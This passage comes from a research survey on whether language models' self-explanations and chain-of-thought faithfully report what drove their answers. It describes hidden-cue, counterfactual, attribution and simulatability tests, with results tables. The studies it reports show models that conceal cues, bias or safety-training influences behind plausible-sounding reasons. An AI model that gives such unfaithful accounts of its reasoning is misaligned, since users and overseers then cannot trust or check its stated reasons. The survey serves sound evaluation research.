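For a real photograph of a brambling, FaithTrace produced "orange mottled plumage", while explanations from two earlier methods mentioned birdseed and feeding on the ground. One of these methods, TEXTER (*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, 2025), first isolates the features that contributed to the prediction, but still chooses words for them by similarity.

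On the same standard network, TEXTER's top phrase pointed in a direction that lowered the predicted class's logit for 25% of images, compared with 39% for the other earlier method and 4% for FaithTrace. FaithTrace was bound to do well because it selects phrases by this score, but the other two results suggest that choosing phrases by similarity often gives the wrong one. FaithTrace can choose only from phrases that other language models suggest, so it will miss any reason they do not propose.

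*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from a convolutional network's prediction to find the channels, or feature detectors, that contributed most in one layer. For each channel, it collects images in which that channel was especially relevant. A language model then names what those images have in common, relates the name to the highlighted part of the original image, and writes a summary.

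For a photograph classified as an American chameleon, the summary attributed 41% to "lizards", 21% to elongated shapes, 21% to green leaves or stems, 9% to scaly texture and 8% to circular holes, found in the lizard's eye. These add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of the top five channels' combined contribution rather than of the whole prediction.

The classifier supplies the percentages, and the language model adds the names and reasons. For example, the language model described the leaves as the chameleon's natural habitat, although the measurements show only that a channel responding to leaves was relevant. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, a channel associated with wooden sticks responded to the French fries. The language model explained that fries often accompany cheeseburgers, but the channel may respond to any row of sticks. Herrewijnen and colleagues support using language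 models to make technical explanations accessible. They warn that the models may over-interpret the evidence or invent causal claims, and they recommend a verification step. Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate explanations of eight images, but the volunteers could compare the text only with the relevance maps, not with what the network had computed.

### Asking the model itself

People now usually get a rationale by asking a language model to explain its own answer, which requires no explanation dataset for the task. The model generates a likely reply to "Why?", based on the text it learned from and its later training to be helpful. Herrewijnen and colleagues also count chain-of-thought reasoning as a self-explanation.

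When a transformer explains an earlier answer, its attention mechanism can draw on the internal states at the positions of the question and answer, as well as on the words themselves. Some information about how the answer arose may therefore be available, so the claim that a model has no access to it is too strong if taken literally. But those states do not come with a record of which ones caused the answer, and training may not teach the model to report them.

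Access also depends on what remains in the conversation. If an application deletes the model's reasoning before the user asks for an explanation, the model can no longer use the states it computed for that text and has to reconstruct its reasons from the question and answer.

The dispute is therefore about whether the model uses the available information or infers a reason as an outsider would. If a model labels "not good" as negative and cites the word "not", either process could have produced the explanation, because anyone who understands English could write it. There would be stronger evidence that the model uses the information if it described its own behaviour more accurately than another model could from the same text.

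Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, but they also say that acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe. Evaluating the argument can be enough for someone who only needs to check the answer. For example, a reader can see that holding a stick contradicts being empty-handed without knowing how the network reached its label. But the same explanation could mislead someone checking whether the network relies on a shortcut, because it would be just as convincing if the network had ignored the premise.

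## Tests of whether a rationale reports what drove the answer

A reader can judge whether a rationale supports an answer, but only an experiment can test whether it reports what produced the answer. Most experiments change the input and check whether the rationale mentions the change that altered the answer. Others compare attributions, alter the network's internal activity or test the stated reason directly. Because there is no ground truth to compare with, any of these tests can pass an unfaithful rationale or fail a faithful one.

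### Hidden cues

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts to suggest a particular answer. Some cues attributed an answer to an expert, and others were patterns in the positions of the correct options in worked examples. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chain-of-thought reasoning. Because the prompts with and without the cue are otherwise identical, a switch to the cued answer is good evidence that the cue had an effect.

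Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought before they answer. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarizes both studies and extends the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue, then with each of six cues that pointed to the same wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, Young used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue. It did in 70% of these cases overall, and in 40% to 90% for individual models. Young also tried a second method that counts certain telltale phrases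 as an acknowledgement and sends only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| Cue | Answers switched | Acknowledged (single judge) | Acknowledged (phrases, then panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
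| An answer from unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor's opinion. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the single judge often decided that the reasoning did not depend on the professor's view. Young did not check either method against human labels, so it is unclear which is more accurate. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 75% under the single judge, nearly twice what Chen's team had found. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference.

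Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. A rough keyword search found the cue in about 87% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A test of the reasoning can therefore greatly overstate how often the explanation that users read mentions the cue.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that the test relies on a weakness that models lose as they improve. If a model ignores the professor, there is no influence to report, and the test provides no information about the model's other explanations. They point out that Anthropic said in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness.

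The cues still switched between 20% and 45% of answers on average in Young's models, depending on the model, and the most susceptible was Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newest. But some of the cues were blunt, and one told the model to use the leaked answer. Models may also have become better at reporting cues. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models do. Whether models report a cue also depends on its type. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

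Another objection to the cue test is that an explanation can omit the cue and still be faithful in what it does say. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested three small language models and found that at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed the cue test. They then replaced the reasoning in the failed cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had influenced some of them. They also found that reasoning that never mentioned the cue could carry part of the cue's effect on the answer. This could happen if the cue led the model to write a one-sided argument, which then led it to the answer.

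Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the cue. For the professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% for one model at $k=16$, but stayed below 50% for the other two. For cues in metadata or in the marking of the options, it hardly rose at all. They interpret the increase as a sign that the explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if only 10% of responses mention a cue, the chance that at least one in 16 does is $1-0.9^{16}$, or 81%. The reasoning may be a real cause of the answer, but a user who reads a single response would still see no mention of the professor's opinion nine times out of ten, and so could not tell whether it mattered.

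### Inserted words

A cue test covers only the influences the tester thought to plant. In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed inserting random words into the input instead. If a word changes the predicted label and the explanation of the new prediction does not mention it, the explanation counts as unfaithful. For example, "A woman is walking her dog in the park" entails "A person is in the park". Inserting "crowded" before "park" in the second sentence should change the label from entailment to neutral, and a faithful explanation should mention "crowded".

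Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, describe a loophole that Siegel's team had identified a year earlier. An explanation that repeats the whole input mentions every inserted word, so it always passes, although it gives no information about which words mattered. Their solution is to check whether explanations mention influential words more often than other words. Let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. The original score and the simplest corrected score are

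$$P(M=1\mid D=1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{corr}(M,D).$$

An earlier version of the corrected score uses the size of the change in the label probabilities instead of $D$, so it requires access to those probabilities.

Suppose a tester inserts 100 words, of which 10 change the label. Model A's explanations are selective, while model B's mention almost everything.

| | Influential words mentioned (of 10) | Other words mentioned (of 90) | Original score | Correlation |
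|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 18 | 80% | 0.41 |
| Model B | 9 | 81 | 90% | 0 |

Model B has the better original score, but its explanations are no more likely to mention a word that affected its answer than one that did not.

Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, using 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. Larger models generally had higher correlations. Instruction-tuned models did better than plain pretrained models on one dataset and worse on another, largely because their explanations differed in length. The correction made a big difference. Across all settings, the original score explained 6% of the variation in the earlier correlational score, while the simpler correlation explained 92%. A later version of the study, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, covers 75 models.

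Inserting a random word rarely produces a natural sentence. Siegel and colleagues used a language model to rate the edited sentences and kept only the most natural 5%, because many in the top 20% still read oddly. Mayne and colleagues object that such edits are often irrelevant to the task or unlike real data. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, add that the inserted word may not be the only reason for the new answer, because the model may now rely on another part of the text. An explanation that cites only that other part would fail the test even if partly right. The test also checks for the word itself, so it misses synonyms and does not distinguish explanations that give the word as a reason from those that merely repeat it.

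### Changed concepts

Explanations usually refer to concepts such as a person's age or experience rather than to single words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore change one concept at a time in *Walk the Talk?*. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and picked the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it picked the older candidate, now a woman, in 70% of trials. The explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

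The test compares two numbers for each concept $C$ in a question $x$. The causal effect measures how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes:

$$\text{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{c'\in V'}D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big).$$

Here $V'$ is the set of alternative values for the concept, $x_{c\to c'}$ is the question after the change, $P(Y\mid x)$ is the distribution of answers, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The explanation-implied effect is the probability that an explanation presents the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and its altered versions:

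$$\text{EE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c'\in V}P(C\in E\mid x_{c\to c'}),$$

where $V$ includes the original value and $E$ is the set of concepts that the explanation presents as influences. If the swap is the only alternative in the nursing example, gender has a causal effect of $0.70\ln(0.70/0.26)+0.30\ln(0.30/0.74)=0.42$ and an implied effect of 0. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across all its concepts.

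A second language model lists the concepts, rewrites the questions and identifies which concepts each explanation presents as influences. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of a question. They used a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts, because 50 responses give only a noisy estimate of the response distribution. They tested 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table shows the average scores with 90% credible intervals.

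| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence, but the individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. Yet those actions had a causal effect of only 0.03 on the answer, while the men's wealth, which the explanations never mentioned, had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues conclude that the explanations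 hid the influence of safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgements about social groups.

GPT-3.5's answers showed a bias based on wealth, but its explanations almost never mentioned wealth. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, the model became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich. It still scored 0.72 on this question because its explanations correctly cited the men's actions, which had a larger effect. A good average score can therefore obscure the omission that matters most to a user.

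A medical question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and asked how to manage her condition long term. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but the explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

Changing one concept at a time can miss the influence of concepts that are each sufficient for the answer, a problem Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrated with "1 OR 1". If a patient has two symptoms and either is enough for a diagnosis, changing just one has no effect, so a faithful explanation that cites both will score badly. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also fail when concepts are correlated. When Mayne and colleagues applied it to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent records.

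*Necessary or Sufficient? (2026)* applies a similar approach to eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. It tests whether changing one of the three features that a model ranks as its most important reasons changes the output, and whether the cited features are enough to preserve the output. Higher-ranked features tended to have more effect, both when the researchers substituted a contrasting value and when they left the feature blank, which suggests that the rankings contain some real information. However, the inputs were synthetic, and stronger edits produced higher scores, so a score depends on the edit as well as the explanation.

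### Agreement with attributions

In 2024, Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank proposed CC-SHAP, a test that does not edit the meaning of the input. It calculates each input token's Shapley value for the model's answer and again for its explanation. The explanation scores well if the same tokens contributed to both.

In the first "not good" example, the Shapley values for the answer were +0.55 for "not" and −0.15 for "good". If the values for the explanation are 0.50 and 0.10, the cosine similarity between the two pairs is 0.89, which indicates close agreement. If they were 0.10 and 0.50 instead, the similarity would be −0.07, because the explanation would depend mainly on "good" while the answer depends mainly on "not".

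Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this kind, including most of the earlier ones, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other, and a model can be consistent without revealing how it works. This fairly describes CC-SHAP. If a classifier labels every hypothesis containing "sleeping" as a contradiction, both its label and its explanation may depend heavily on that word. The two would then be consistent, even if the explanation said that nobody can run and sleep at once, a fact the classifier never used.

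CC-SHAP also does not account for what the explanation means. If an answer depends strongly on the word "not", the false explanation "the word 'not' played no part" could still score high, because the explanation would also depend strongly on "not".

CC-SHAP scores can also mislead if the attributions are themselves unfaithful. Both sets of attributions come from the same masked inputs, so if masking makes the model behave strangely, it can push both sets in the same direction and make them agree when they otherwise wouldn't. Random error in the estimates has the opposite effect, making the two sets differ even when the same tokens mattered. Neither a high nor a low score can then establish whether the explanation is faithful. CC-SHAP is more useful as a warning, since a large disagreement that persists with precise estimates and different masking methods would need explaining.

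### Changes inside the network

Activation patching tests which parts of a network's internal activity affect its output. The researcher runs the model on one input and saves its activations, then runs it on an altered input that produces a different output. During the second run, the researcher replaces the activations at one position and layer with the saved ones. If the original output returns, that part of the network carried information that the output depended on.

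*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) does this for both the answer and the explanation. Its measure, Causal Faithfulness, is high when the same parts of the network matter for both. Among models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, those with alignment training tended to give explanations that were more faithful by this measure and also more plausible. Yeo and colleagues argue that the method avoids the unnatural inputs that undermine other tests.

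Patching does not fully remove this problem, because a patched run combines activations from two different inputs in a way that might never occur in normal use. Bhan and colleagues also object that the method locates the parts of the network that matter but does not examine what they represent. The same layer could represent "a woman is a person" while the model answers and "a person is a woman" while it explains.

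Bhan and colleagues' own method, NeuroFaith, tries to check an explanation against the content of the model's internal states. Suppose a model is asked for the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, answers "Sweden", and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed it. NeuroFaith takes internal states from the layers and positions that most affect the answer and translates them into concepts or short texts. If Bergman appears in the translation, the internal states support the explanation. The result depends on the quality of the translation, which can miss information or add information that the states don't contain. Bhan and colleagues accept that NeuroFaith still measures a form of self-consistency, although it compares the explanation with internal activity instead of another output.

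Another approach changes the network's weights. Martin Tutek and colleagues train a model to unlearn one step of its reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava applied this to reasoning that had failed the cue test. For one small Llama model, at least half of the cases they could evaluate contained a step that affected the answer. But unlearning may damage other knowledge, so a changed answer doesn't prove the model had used that step. The test is also lenient, because the whole text passes if even one step affects the answer.

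### Contradicting the reason

A more direct test is to tell the model that its stated reason is false. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an explanation as faithful if contradicting it changes the prediction. For the adult with the stick, the explanation was that holding a stick means using one's hands. The tester could add a statement that holding a stick does not require hands. If the model no longer finds a contradiction with "empty-handed", the stated reason seems to have affected its answer.

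Chuang and colleagues' score avoids deleting words and, unlike CC-SHAP, tests the meaning of the explanation. They prove that, in theory, the score separates faithful from unfaithful explanations. They also rewrite explanations until their scores improve, and report consistent improvements on three datasets.

When a tester contradicts the reason a model gave, the model might change its answer out of deference to the new statement, even if it never used that reason. Young's experiments show that many models follow a confident statement even when it points to a wrong answer. Conversely, a model with two good reasons may keep its answer when the tester contradicts one of them, even though its explanation was accurate. A useful control would be to contradict an equally relevant fact that the explanation did not cite. If that changed the answer just as often, the test would be measuring deference.

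### Whether the reason is enough

In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) ask whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the output. When the explanation is a set of highlighted words, a tester can keep those words and vary the rest of the input. A free-text explanation does not specify what to keep, so they consider all the inputs that could have led to the same explanation. The explanation is sufficient if the model gives similar outputs for all of these inputs.

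Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which inputs are likely. Suppose the explanation for a model's negative label on a review is that the review contains the word "not", and the model would label "not good" as negative but "not bad" as positive. The explanation is sufficient in a collection where every "not" comes before a word of praise, but not in one where "not bad" is common. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that if a model's output can vary among inputs that share an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another.

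Their solution is to have the model supply the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues carry out the test in four steps:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It writes an explanation.
3. Given only the explanation and an instruction, it writes alternative inputs that fit.
4. It answers the alternative inputs, and the researchers compare these answers with the original one.

The researchers call the score self-consistent sufficiency because it uses the model's own beliefs about which inputs fit the explanation. They expected this to favour the model, but its explanations were generally insufficient. The scores correlated only weakly with model size and accuracy. They could predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal states, which might help flag bad explanations without running the whole test.

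Insufficiency is not strong evidence of unfaithfulness, because an explanation can name the main cause of an answer and still leave out background conditions, as people's explanations usually do. A low score may also result from poor alternative inputs rather than a poor explanation. However, an explanation that repeats the whole input will appear sufficient, because it fits only that input. Like the original word-insertion test, this test therefore needs a limit on how much of the input an explanation may repeat.

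### How far the tests agree

Different tests often give different results for the same explanation. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) applied two faithfulness measures to models' self-explanations and found that the results can differ substantially. They then used the highest-scoring explanations as worked examples in prompts. Whether this improved the model's accuracy depended partly on which measure they had used to select the explanations.

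The tests also disagree about whether better models explain themselves more faithfully.

| Test | Finding on size or capability |
|---|---|
| Hidden cues (Young) | Almost no relation to size among 12 models |
| Inserted words (Siegel and colleagues) | Larger models do better |
| Changed concepts (Matton and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 scored above two more advanced models |
| Sufficiency (Nguyen and colleagues) | Weak correlation with size |

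The studies used different models and tasks, so the conflict may not be due to the tests alone. Nguyen and colleagues report that their scores match those of targeted edits to the input where both tests apply. But Sun found that training a model to do better on one measure often fails to improve others, which suggests that the measures capture different properties.

Shanklin and colleagues' analysis can help explain such conflicts. They argue that every test depends on three choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Their analysis covers attributions and highlighted words, but it also applies to rationales. The word-insertion test treats an explanation as a claim to name every decisive word, FaithLM treats it as a claim that the stated reason was necessary, and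 Nguyen and colleagues treat it as a claim that the reason was sufficient. If either of two symptoms alone would have led to a diagnosis, an explanation that cites only one can pass the sufficiency test and fail the other two. An auditor therefore has to decide what readers will take the explanation to claim before choosing a test.

### Do the tests suit self-explanations at all?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations because language models violate the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. They say the models vary randomly between runs, are sensitive to small changes in wording and rely on knowledge from training. They add that edited inputs can cause refusals, and that text written by another language model may contain patterns that the tested model can exploit.

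The concern about random variation applies to Young's results above, because Young ran each model only once on each version of a question. The sixth cue, which only moved the target answer to the first position, switched 186 of 5,976 answers. If all of those switches happened by chance, a similar number would make up more than a quarter of the 650 switches attributed to the model's supposed earlier answer. Some of the explanations that didn't mention the supposed earlier answer may therefore have been for switches it didn't cause.

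But the argument doesn't rule out every test. Matton and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question, so random variation affects their results much less. A tester can measure sensitivity to wording by adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length as the cue and counting how often the answer changes. Knowledge from training is harder to deal with. If the answer stays the same after a tester removes everything the explanation cites, the explanation is probably wrong about what the answer depended on, but no further edit to the input can show which facts learned in training produced the answer.

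## Whether rationales help an observer predict the network

Researchers can also test a rationale by checking whether it helps an observer, either a person or another model, predict what the network will do. They call this property simulatability. If a network labels the review "not good" as negative and explains that "not" reverses praise, an observer should expect it to label "not funny" as negative too. Running the network on "not funny" shows whether the observer was right, so the test needs no ground truth about the network's reasoning.

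### Rationales that give away the answer

In early tests, observers predicted the network's output for the same input that the rationale explained. A rationale could help them without explaining anything, since "the label is negative" is enough for a perfect score. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. In one of their examples, a network's rationale for the answer "exhaustion" was that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted.

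Penalizing every leak would rule out most good explanations, because it is hard to justify an answer without revealing it. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations gave away the label about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and 97% of the time on e-SNLI. They therefore adjusted for leakage. They trained a T5 model as the observer and counted an explanation as leaking if the observer could predict the answer from the explanation alone. They then measured how much the observer's accuracy rose when it saw the explanation as well as the input, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two gains:

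$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12\big(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}}+\text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\big).$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy on their examples from 70% to 100%. The other 10 lower its accuracy on theirs from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 26 points, but the adjusted score is (30 − 10)/2 = 10.

When a network explained its own predicted label on natural language inference, the observer predicted 99.97% of the labels, but the adjusted score was only 4.3 points, the same as for human-written explanations. A network that wrote its explanations without seeing its predicted label scored −15.8, because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer.

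Equal weighting makes the score depend heavily on a few cases. If 97% of explanations leak the answer, the remaining 3% determine half of the score. Human ratings would not have been a good substitute, however, because the best predictor of a high rating from crowd workers was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

### Predicting answers to new questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) reduced the problem by asking observers about counterfactual inputs, which are different questions that the explanation is relevant to. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model does say so, the explanation is precise about the model even though it is false about birds.

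GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said it would not be hard to find.

Chen and colleagues scored explanations on two measures. Precision is the share of counterfactual questions that the model answers as the observer expects, counting only questions to which the explanation implies an answer. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so explanations that support predictions about more varied inputs score higher. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It made little difference whether the model reasoned before answering or explained its answer afterwards.

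Precision was also almost unrelated to how plausible raters found the explanation (correlation 0.012), although the raters agreed with one another moderately well (0.388). Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well observers would have done without the explanation. Some questions also required observers to guess what the model had learned. In one example, the explanation compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to show that the hummingbird is heavier, and the observer had to predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

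### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues address both problems by measuring the improvement over a baseline and using counterfactual inputs that stay close to the original. An observer, here a predictor model, sees a question, the tested model's answer and a counterfactual question. It predicts the answer to the counterfactual question once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the predictor's accuracies, the normalized simulatability gain is

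$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}.$$

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they eliminate 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. A negative gain means the explanations made the observer's predictions worse.

The study covers 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The questions come from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of a question and a counterfactual question.

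For six of the datasets, the researchers took both questions in each pair from existing records that differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. This avoids impossible combinations of features and lets two features change together, unlike the tests that insert a word or change one concept. The moral dilemmas had no such records, so the researchers generated those questions from a template.

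Five predictor models made the predictions, and the table gives their average accuracy for some of the tested models. The study calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, and the last column shows how often this happened.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
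| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Across all 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest gain. The smallest models did badly, but beyond a modest size the gain showed no consistent trend as models grew.

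Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were labelled "highly misleading", which is somewhat too strong because the predictors may already have been wrong before they read the explanation. Some errors were also unavoidable, since a model that answers partly at random cannot be fully predictable. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, about twice the 35.6% that the explanations achieved. Most of the shortfall therefore had causes other than this randomness.

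Part of the gain came from reducing the predictors' tendency to predict changes that did not happen. When the tested model kept its answer, the predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. Stronger predictors made this mistake less often and had less room to improve. The figures for individual predictors imply a normalized gain of about a third for the three weaker ones and just under a quarter for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

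### Moral dilemmas

The average gain was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions significantly worse. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain was −30.4%.

In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation was that it followed the principle of not taking active measures because the numbers on both sides were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Gender did not appear in the explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

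Each model answered each question only once, so a single switch could be due to chance. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because the two outcomes were equivalent. That explanation might have been faithful, but the researchers would have had to ask the question many times to find out.

### Other questions and human observers

How much an explanation seems to help also depends on who writes the counterfactual questions and who makes the predictions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared questions that language models wrote freely with questions produced by controlled edits. One edit changes a quantity, turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" Others replace a key term with a related one, add background facts, or change an assumption, for example by asking about a president of France instead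 of a king.

With language models as observers, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one. The question types where explanations helped most also differed between observers. For example, explanations helped the stronger observer little on questions that added background facts, because it already predicted those answers fairly well.

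People benefited much less. Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers, telling them that the answers came from a "robot". Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations that raise confidence this much with so little gain in accuracy could make users trust a model too much.

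The volunteers' notes suggest that they predicted the model's next answer well when the explanation contained a criterion they could apply to the new question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on that answer. In one such case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that it would call police work dangerous.

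The study also casts doubt on using language models in place of human observers. The model observer's yes-or-no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions that people answered. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but their annotators had the narrower task of judging what an explanation logically implied. The gains that Mayne and colleagues report are for model predictors and may not carry over to people.

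### Attributions in words

The same kind of test can directly compare attributions with rationales. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions about short passages. They computed attributions with MExGen, a method related to SHAP, and turned them into statements such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by those sentences. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

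| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most important word or token | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most important sentence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most important sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Attributions helped observers predict the network better than self-explanations written after the answer did, provided that the attributions quoted whole sentences. Rewording the quotes to read more fluently removed most of the benefit.

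The large gain from chain-of-thought reasoning may partly come from another form of leakage. In one case where the predictor succeeded, the reasoning noted that the passage did not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the new question asked when that office was founded. The predictor could work out that the model would decline to answer without learning much about how the model had reached its first answer. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking for the Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to users were more predictive than their chain-of-thought reasoning. The reasoning was about five times as long, which may have made the useful parts harder to find.

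### Do models know themselves better than others do?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family and excluded predictors related to either model. The table shows the normalized gains, with differences calculated before rounding.

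| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations improved prediction more than another model's explanations in every family, even when the other model was stronger. The other model was given the question and the answer, so the extra predictive value must come from information that these do not contain. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the advantage is small. Another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what helps a predictor is available to another model with the question and answer.

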